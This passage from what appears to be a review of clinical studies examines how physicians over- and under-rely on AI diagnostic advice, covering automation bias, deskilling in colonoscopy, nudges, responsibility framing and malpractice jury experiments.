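Hussain and colleagues tested what physicians do when a model contradicts evidence they already trust. They gave 32 physicians, nearly all still in training, 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians chose between two treatments, called red and blue. They first saw results from a simulated clinical trial, in which red always gave better survival. They then saw a simulated model's predictions for the individual patient, and finally information about how the model had been trained and tested.

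In one case, the model predicted no survival benefit from the red treatment, and 21 of the 32 physicians (66%) switched to the blue one. When it also predicted worse side effects from red, 28 (88%) switched. The physicians made these choices before learning anything about the model's quality. In another case, 23 switched to blue, and only three changed their choice again after learning that the model had not been trained on similar patients.

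Hussain and colleagues interpret these switches as a tendency towards automation bias. They also see signs of algorithm aversion in the physicians' written comments. One physician wrote that when the trial and the model disagreed, the model's data "was easy to throw out", and another wrote that the predictions "rarely changed my mind".

The evidence for aversion is weak. Preferring a clinical trial to an unfamiliar model is reasonable in medicine. The physicians also never learned any patient's outcome, so they could not have been reacting to mistakes by the model. Nor do the comments show that the same physician trusted the model too much in one case and too little in another.

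The evidence for automation bias has weaknesses too. The cases had no correct answer, and switching treatment may be sensible when a model that suits the patient predicts no benefit and more side effects. The screen also labelled the trial data "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant. The clearest sign of over-reliance is that most physicians who switched to blue kept that choice after learning that the model had not been trained on patients like theirs.

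### When experts disagree about which advice is correct

To count how often clinicians reject correct advice, researchers must first decide which advice was correct. This is difficult in sleep medicine because scorers reviewing overnight recordings often disagree about where arousals occur. These are brief disruptions of sleep that appear in the brain's electrical activity.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight professional scorers mark arousals in two recordings without AI, then review their work with an AI's suggestions. The researchers compared the results with two reference standards, a consensus built mainly from the scorers' unaided markings and the original clinical scoring, which one expert per recording had done in the hospital whose data had trained the AI.

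The main measure was the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of real events that a scorer marks) with precision (the share of marked events that are real):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| | F1, consensus standard | F1, clinical standard |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers without AI | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Scorers with AI | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| AI alone | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Measured against the consensus, the AI's suggestions did not raise the average F1 score, but excessive rejection was not the reason. With AI, each scorer marked about 13 more real events on average but also about 34 more false ones, so recall rose and precision fell. Kraft and colleagues had set the AI to miss as few arousals as possible, expecting scorers to discard its false suggestions, but the scorers accepted many of them.

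Measured against the clinical standard, scorers did significantly better with AI than without it, but much worse than the AI alone. The AI found 130 of the 160 events, while scorers with AI found an average of 88. On average, scorers left out at least 42 events that the AI had correctly flagged.

Measured against the consensus, the scorers' main error was accepting wrong suggestions, but measured against the clinical standard, it was rejecting right ones. The consensus favours the unaided scorers, whose markings helped create it, and the clinical standard favours the AI, which was trained on similar scoring. A scorer who rejects a suggestion may therefore disagree with the hospital's expert and still agree with most of her colleagues.

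### Stated trust and actual reliance

Clinicians say they trust AI less when patients are sicker. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Acute Care* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency department clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in 2025.

| Patient | Clinicians who would trust AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
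| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |
| Undiagnosed, in an emergency department | 44% |

Trust was significantly higher for stable patients than for each of the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. The survey therefore shows a single drop once a patient is no longer stable, rather than a steady decline with severity.

Clinicians may be right to trust AI less for sicker patients, because mistakes can do these patients more harm and a model may perform worse on complicated cases, as the sepsis model that Sivaraman and colleagues studied appeared to do. In interviews, clinicians said they wanted to check the AI's reasoning and make the final decision themselves. But five of them also discussed a patient with septic shock, and they were more open to AI advice on complex decisions, such as which drug to use to raise blood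 pressure, than on routine ones, such as the first fluids to give. Five people are too few to overturn the survey result, but their answers suggest that trust depends on the decision as well as on how sick the patient is.

The survey measured only what clinicians said about hypothetical patients, and 35 of the 57 had never used AI in practice. What clinicians say about AI advice can differ from how they use it. Radiologists in the study by Gaube and colleagues rated advice as poorer when they believed it came from an AI, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. Radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues mostly considered the AI accurate, yet gave its predictions about a quarter of the proper weight. A hospital would need to compare its clinicians' decisions with the AI's advice to know whether they under-rely on it.

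### Both errors in the same clinician

The same clinician can both over-rely and under-rely on AI advice, because she decides whether to follow it case by case. She may reject correct advice when she feels sure of a wrong diagnosis, then accept wrong advice an hour later because the case is unfamiliar and the suggestion is plausible.

The sleep-scoring experiment offers some direct evidence of this. Judged against the clinical standard, all eight scorers marked more false events with AI than without it. Most of the added events were probably AI suggestions, though some may have come from the scorers' own second look. Seven of the eight also missed more than twice as many events as the AI did, so they left out many of its correct suggestions.

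If a clinician can't tell right advice from wrong, trusting the model more makes her reject less correct advice but accept more wrong advice, and trusting it less does the opposite. The next table uses the earlier example of a clinician who is right in 80 of 100 cases and disagrees with the model in 22.

| How she handles disagreements | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Cases right |
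|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 16 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows the model half the time, at random | 8 | 3 | 85 |
| Always follows the model | 0 | 6 | 90 |
| Follows 12 right suggestions and one wrong one | 4 | 1 | 91 |

More trust raises the clinician's accuracy here because the model is right in most of their disagreements. In a group of patients where the model was usually wrong when they disagreed, more trust would lower her accuracy. Only the clinician in the last row, who can partly tell right advice from wrong, makes few errors of both kinds and outperforms the model.

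We don't have a direct test that changed clinicians' general trust in AI and counted how often they rejected correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues' experiment comes close, because it found that written reasons helped medical students when the AI's advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

More trust could also make the estimates of radiologists like those in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment better in some cases and worse in others. Suppose the radiologist who saw the shadow gave the AI's predictions full weight but still ignored the overlap with her own evidence. After the 2% prediction, her estimate would fall from 50% to 16% instead of 39%, much closer to the rational 10%. But after the 30% prediction, it would rise to 79% instead of 59%, even further from the rational 40%.

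The right amount of trust also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a typical radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a missed condition. By that estimate, she should act on a positive finding if its chance of being right is above one in three, but accept an all-clear only if that chance is above two in three. General advice to trust the AI more, or less, would lead her to get at least one of these decisions wrong.

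Agarwal and colleagues suggest dividing the cases between the AI and radiologists instead. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists did better with its predictions than without them, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did best without seeing its predictions. The researchers calculate that most cases should therefore go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to both. This assumes that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes. If they learned to combine the AI's predictions correctly with their own evidence, many more cases should go to both.

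## Experience, time pressure and repeated use

Many people expect experienced clinicians to resist wrong AI advice better than beginners do. Experienced clinicians may resist it because they know enough to recognise a mistake, or because they pay less attention to the AI. Only the knowledge is real protection, because clinicians who pay less attention also reject more correct advice. Reliance can also change when clinicians are short of time, or after they have used the same system for months.

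### Whether experience protects clinicians

Some experiments support the belief that experience makes clinicians less prone to automation bias. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study, the most experienced radiologists did far better than the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when software disagreed with it.

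Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among pathology experts. They sorted the experts into four bands of experience and measured reliance on a 0 to 1 scale much like weight of advice. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band, so experts with more than 15 years of practice would score about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest band, so we know little about beginners.

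The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the most experienced experts, who relied on it less, may therefore have missed some of its benefit.

Experience showed no protective effect in Hedman and colleagues' eardrum study or Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment. In the *Nature Medicine* study described by Axis Imaging News, experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI.

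The results may be mixed partly because years of practice are only a rough guide to skill at a particular task. Of two radiologists with 20 years of experience, one may read 50 mammograms a day and the other a few a month. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring skill directly.

### How an average can hide opposite effects

In an older study that Roy and colleagues cite as a warning against pooling different readers, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the work of 50 readers who had interpreted mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious spots. They ranked the readers by how well each told cancers from healthy breasts. With the software's prompts, sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 least discriminating readers and fell by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating.

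The gain was measured on 45 fairly easy cancers, most of which the software had marked, and the loss on 15 difficult ones. Strong readers' detection can fall the most on difficult cancers, because weaker readers tend to miss them anyway. When the software leaves such a cancer unmarked, a strong reader who would have found it without the software may take the missing prompt as reassurance and make an omission error.

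An overall average would hide this harm. The 44 readers made 1,980 judgements of the easy cancers, so a gain of 1.6 percentage points means about 32 more detections. The other six made 90 judgements of the difficult cancers, so a loss of 14.5 points means about 13 fewer. If the prompts changed nothing else, average sensitivity across all 3,000 judgements would rise by about 0.6 points. A hospital that saw only this average would conclude that the software was slightly helpful, even though its best readers were missing more of the cancers that only they were likely to find.

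The evidence for the harm is thin because it rests on about 13 judgements by six people. Povyakalo and colleagues also chose the cut-offs between stronger and weaker readers, and between easier and harder cancers, after seeing the data. Some of the six best readers were probably partly lucky, and would have done a little worse the next time even without prompts.

### Time pressure

Clinicians in a hurry might follow the AI's advice more often because they have less time to check it, but earlier research outside medicine is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less.

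In their own experiment, the pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each image, with a ten-second countdown on the screen for half of them. The errors in the table are average distances from the true percentage, in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
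| Average error in those negative consultations | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Negative consultations made up 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, and the countdown did not affect how often they happened. When they did, however, the experts' estimates were about eight points further from the truth under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

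Both halves of this conclusion are uncertain, because the analysis of negative consultations is purely descriptive. We estimate from the published spread of the errors that the eight-point difference has a standard error of about six points, so it could easily be due to chance. The counts are identical, but with 280 assessments in each condition, the true rates could still differ by about four percentage points in either direction.

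The rise in reliance is better supported (p = 0.017), but it may have been sensible. The experts' own estimates were worse under the countdown, which gave them a reason to rely more on the AI. Time pressure added 0.5 points to their average error with the AI's help and 1.7 points without it, although the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. The measure of reliance also includes ordinary variation between two readings of an image, which is probably greater when the experts are hurried.

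The AI reduced the average error, but it was less helpful for deciding whether a sample passed the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing. The experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 assessments, and 38 of those switches were wrong.

A countdown also differs from the time pressure pathologists usually face. They have many samples to get through, but they can choose which ones to examine for longer. A pathologist with a long queue might spend less time on every sample that the AI classifies as normal, and this experiment could not detect that.

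### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians who use a system for long enough might learn from their patients' outcomes when to distrust it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

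The AI's labels were uninformative, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

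| | Effective drug (correct rating 50) | Useless drug (correct rating 0) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians treated the two groups differently and came to believe that the drug worked better in one of them. After seeing all the outcomes, the 105 physicians in the experiment with the effective drug rated the AI's reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5, above the neutral midpoint. Their ratings were not significantly related to how often they gave the drug to either group.

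The physicians gave the effective drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others, so about 65% of the first group would recover and 48% of the second. This difference seemed to confirm the labels, but it arose because the physicians had followed them. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the patients she had given the drug, who were equally likely to recover in both groups. Even then, she would have seen about 27 such patients in one group and 17 in the other, so few that a sizeable difference could appear by chance.

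Chance can't explain why the average ratings were so far off in the experiment with the useless drug. Some physicians may have rated how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting how often untreated patients did. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, and 70% of treated patients recovered.

The experiments don't show that the physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI. Neither experiment included a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human expert, and the same researchers had found a similar pattern in members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based. It may also be reasonable to follow a classification when a physician knows nothing else about a disease, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. The physicians chose treatments in a single session, so the experiments are only indirect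 evidence about diagnosis over months.

Learning from outcomes may be even harder in diagnosis. The physicians in these experiments saw the result of every decision within seconds. A radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear may never hear that the patient had cancer, or may hear about it a year later, after forgetting the AI's advice.

### Whether AI teaches or replaces skill

Repeated use could also change how well clinicians work without the AI. They may learn from its advice or lose skills they no longer practise, which researchers call deskilling.

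He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, studied learning in 576 medical trainees who were new to diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans. In their first experiment, 336 trainees attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then took a test in which they classified 30 scans as benign or malignant. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI support in the workshop, in the test, in both or in neither. The AI outlined the suspicious spot in the lung, listed its measurements and gave a probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 test scans (83.3%).

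Half of the test scans showed cancer, so we can calculate specificity from the published results for accuracy and sensitivity.

| AI support | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.9% | 56.7% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 74.7% | 67.3% |
| Diagnoses only | 75.5% | 70.6% | 80.4% |
| Both | 81.3% | 83.3% | 79.3% |

Trainees who had seen the AI only in the workshop were 3.2 points more accurate than those who never saw it, although both groups made their diagnoses alone. Their specificity rose by more than their sensitivity fell, and the fall in sensitivity was not statistically significant. They therefore seem to have learned more than just to diagnose cancer less readily.

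Trainees who had the AI only during the diagnoses became more accurate but missed more cancers. Their sensitivity was 8.3 points lower than that of trainees without AI, or about one more missed cancer per trainee. For a patient, the additional missed cancers may outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms.

The workshop with AI also reduced trainees' later under-reliance on the AI's advice. They rejected 15.5% of its correct predictions, compared with 22.8% among those who first used the AI during the diagnoses. Both groups disagreed with about two thirds of its wrong predictions, so the training had no clear effect on over-reliance, though the AI was wrong on only five scans.

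In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, one group had AI support for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On the last 15, these trainees were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for those who had worked alone throughout. A third group, who had seen a simpler version of the AI in the workshop, scored 82.4%.

This is good evidence that people can learn from an AI while they use it, but the test came straight after the practice, so it does not show that the learning lasted. The 87.7% figure is also surprisingly high, since the AI was right on only 83.3% of the full set of scans and the trainees had less than two hours of teaching. Another team should repeat the experiment before hospitals plan their training around it.

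Studies in other fields have found the opposite. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which students practised maths with a chatbot that gave complete solutions, and did worse once they lost access to it. He and colleagues suggest that a student can copy a solution without thinking about the problem, whereas their trainees still had to look at the scan and could see what the AI had marked on it. The trainees also had an incentive to make an effort, because the top 3% won a cash prize. The experiments did not measure effort, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

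AI support in training may also make second opinions slightly less useful, because trainees who learn from the same AI may make the same mistakes. He et al. calculated how often a majority of three trainees would be right. For trainees who had AI only in the workshop, the majority was right 73.3% of the time, 6.4 percentage points less than if their errors had been independent. The gap was 5.1 points for trainees who never saw the AI.

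### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Trainees have little skill to lose, so concern about deskilling is mostly about experts. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. A standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma.

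*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

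The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The endoscopists had no AI advice on the screen, so following wrong advice cannot explain the drop. More plausibly, they had come to expect the AI to direct their attention and searched less carefully without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and speculated that over-reliance was part of the cause. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI, which gives this explanation some support.

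The cause remains uncertain because the study is observational. After AI was introduced, patients were randomly assigned to have it or not, but they weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after its introduction. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were at least 60, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. The reason for the colonoscopy, for example, was unknown for 37% of patients.

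Other changes between autumn and winter, such as in workload or the kinds of patients doctors referred, could also have affected detection. Every centre in the study introduced AI, so there was no comparison group to show whether detection would have fallen anyway.

We also can't tell how much the decline would matter to patients. Endoscopists found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, in the two periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). They found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight afterwards. These results are reassuring, but advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare to rule out a harmful change.

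If the effect is real, trials may also overstate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the same endoscopists work both with and without AI in a trial, using it could make their unaided examinations worse, and part of the measured benefit would then come from a weaker comparison group.

### Why a Norwegian study found no decline

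Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) 5 mm or larger.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
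|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they used it but had no significant effect on the experienced ones. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the periods before and after AI.

It is misleading to say that the inexperienced group kept more than half of its gain, because the better detectors did more of the work in the last period. Three of the seven endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that period, and all three had started with below-average detection rates. If every endoscopist had kept the same rate as before AI, this shift alone would have raised the group's rate to 35.8%. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for who performed each colonoscopy, shows almost no change (odds ratio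 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

Pedersen and colleagues classify six endoscopists as having lost skill, five as having gained it and two as unchanged. These labels are too strong, because none of the 13 changes is larger than twice its standard error. We might see this pattern if AI had no lasting effect on anyone and detection rates varied by chance, but it could also include real gains and losses that cancel out.

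The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), an interval compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The adjusted odds ratio in the Polish study was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). We calculate from these intervals that, if the true effects were equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

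The studies also measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not detect a decline that affected only the smallest growths. The stable number of advanced adenomas in Poland is consistent with such a decline. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians even while they were using it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

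The Norwegian study planned its measurements in advance but, like the Polish one, had no comparison group that never used AI. For the inexperienced endoscopists, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last periods. They would probably have improved with practice over that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI.

In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, endoscopists' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and endoscopists who already had high rates improved faster. The letter *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists may improve over three years anyway. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of time, researchers would need to randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how both groups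 perform without it.

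## Training, prompts and accountability

A hospital that can't improve its AI system can still try to change how clinicians use it. It can train them, prompt them to check doubtful advice, or change who is held accountable for mistakes. Most of these remedies are meant to reduce over-reliance. Ignoring the AI would also do this, so a fair test must also show whether clinicians still accept correct advice. Most tests so far don't report this.

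### AI training and medical training

There is little evidence that training in AI helps clinicians recognise when a system is likely to be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong advice lowered the scores of physicians who had received 20 hours of AI training. Cusacovich and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more if the physicians have also had AI training, but a larger average benefit doesn't show that trained physicians catch more of the models' errors. The most direct evidence comes from the lung-scan experiment by He and colleagues, in which practice with the AI reduced trainees' under-reliance but had no clear effect on their over-reliance.

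Ordinary medical training may offer more protection. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that underlines sentences in a child's records that match the official criteria for autism, counts the criteria met and suggests a diagnosis. The 21 participants ranged from medical students to practising clinicians, and none had formal education in AI. Each read the records of four real children, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

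| Software's suggestion | Correct decisions, medical training complete | Correct decisions, still in training | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9 of 16 (56%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 62.5% |
| Wrong | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 40.0% |
| No software | 15 of 22 (68%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 66.7% |

The effect of a wrong suggestion differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.031). Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but can also lead clinicians to dismiss correct advice.

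Ten decisions with wrong advice are weak evidence for that conclusion. If we compare only those ten, a difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The ten decisions also concern only two children, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's records stating that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and two of the six participants who saw its suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the same records without it.

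Participants' confidence was not a useful sign of these mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.40 when the software was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI training as a remedy but did not test it.

### A traffic light beside the advice

A nudge changes how people see a choice without limiting what they can choose. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians already trained in using language models. Each physician worked through six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

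The trial's nudge combined a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes with a warning about the particular case, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial registration. When a physician in the nudge group opened a recommendation, the top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets. Below it, a coloured light showed the average confidence rating that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) gave the recommendation.

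| Average confidence | Light |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets | Red |
| At least that high, but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

If ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets is 90% and the three models give ratings of 95%, 90% and 70%, the average rating is 85% and the light is red. The light is green only if all three ratings are 100%, so a single rating of 99% would turn it orange.

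Without knowing which group each physician was in, reviewers scored the answers, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the best evidence that a prompt can improve decisions when some of the advice is wrong. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points on them. On the same assumption, wrong advice in the earlier trial lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points per affected case, so the prompt might undo roughly half the harm. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

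The published results do not separate cases with correct advice from cases with incorrect advice, so we don't know whether the nudge also made physicians reject correct recommendations. It may have, since an orange light can appear beside correct advice. We also don't know which part of the nudge worked, because every physician in the group saw both parts.

The light may not have made physicians any less prone to automation bias. It gave them a second opinion, in effect, from three models, and a physician who distrusts a recommendation because the light is red may be deferring to the light instead of checking the case. Patients would still benefit if the light were accurate. But it may be less accurate in a hospital than in the trial, because the three models may spot planted errors more easily than mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself. One of the three is also from the same family as the model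 that wrote the recommendations, and could well make the same mistakes.

### Asking physicians to judge the AI

A simpler prompt is to ask clinicians whether they believe the AI. The aim is trust calibration, or matching their trust to the system's reliability. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested this on 20 physicians in Japan. Each had three minutes per case to read a patient's medical history and a list of ten diagnoses from AI Monshin, software that questions patients on a tablet, and then give up to three diagnoses. By design, the list included the correct diagnosis in ten of the 20 cases. Half of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

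The question did not help. Physicians who answered it were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for those who did not. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit is unlikely.

| Right diagnosis | Physicians said it was on the list | Physicians said it was not |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 87 | 13 |
| Not on the list | 64 | 36 |

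The physicians could partly tell good lists from bad ones, but they recognised only 36 of the 100 bad lists. Afterwards, their median estimate of the software's accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 45% among the physicians who had not answered the question. That difference was not statistically significant, and it gives no sign that the question made anyone more sceptical.

When physicians judged the list correctly, their own diagnosis was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. This doesn't show that better calibration produces better diagnoses, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can look for it on the list, and her knowledge would explain both results. Sakamoto and colleagues also did not compare the two groups separately on good and bad lists, so we don't know how better calibration affects the use of correct advice.

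The question may have failed because it gave physicians no information for judging the list. Sakamoto and colleagues contrast the question with an earlier drone simulation, in which the system warned people when they trusted it too much, and their performance improved. The traffic light similarly showed physicians which recommendations to doubt. Prompts may therefore need to include information about the case, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

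### Telling physicians who is responsible

People may take less care when they share responsibility with others, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A physician who thinks the developer will share the blame might check the AI's advice less. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether the way a hospital divides responsibility affects diagnoses.

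Researchers randomly assigned 96 physicians in China to four groups of 24. The control group was not told how responsibility was divided. The others read statements that gave the physician full responsibility, divided it equally between the physician and the AI's developers, or used a "dynamic" arrangement that reminded physicians of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. All the physicians then diagnosed ten written cases. For each case, they gave a first diagnosis, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change their answer.

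| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 59.2% | 15.0 |
| Full | 59.6% | 19.3 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 38.3 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 4.0 |

Giving physicians full responsibility made almost no difference to their accuracy. Physicians in the dynamic group were 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Physicians with equal responsibility seemed to do worse, but their 9.6-point drop in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.07). But their confidence was much further from their accuracy, which fits the idea that they had become less careful.

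Physicians in the dynamic and equal groups agreed with the AI more often, and changed more of their diagnoses, than those in the other two groups, so the reminders did not work by making physicians resist the AI. If GPT-5.2 was usually right when it disagreed with a physician, the reminders probably reduced under-reliance, but then the equal group should have improved too. Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, or how physicians responded to right and wrong advice separately, so we can't tell whether the reminders reduced over-reliance or under-reliance.

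The four-point gap in the dynamic group is also surprisingly small. Each physician judged only ten cases, so even a well-calibrated physician's average confidence would normally differ from her share of correct answers by about eight points through chance alone. Another team should repeat the experiment before a hospital relies on its results.

The dynamic arrangement may have worked for reasons other than responsibility. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible physicians felt, and they did not test a neutral reminder, such as "please check this case again", for physicians who disagreed with the AI. The arrangement's reminders also can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because only disagreement triggers them. Liu and Wu add that physicians who see such reminders every day may start to ignore them.

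### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the AI

The physicians in that experiment faced no real consequences. In practice, a clinician who rejects correct advice may have to defend that decision in court, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that the AI's advice would count against her. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one such experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and participants decided whether to side with the patient in the resulting lawsuit.

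| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors judged it more harshly when the AI had found the bleeding. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes hindsight bias, which may explain the difference. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. A correct AI warning could have the same effect, because it shows that the bleeding was detectable at the time.

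Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether a different workflow would protect the radiologist. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a similar patient. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, with the AI's result in view. Others read that she had interpreted it without the AI, then again with it, and reached the same conclusion both times.

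Among participants who read about a single interpretation, 106 of 142 (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care. With two interpretations, the figure was 74 of 140 (52.9%). We calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33 percentage points for the difference. As AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out, the lower figure is close to the result when the radiologist does not use AI.

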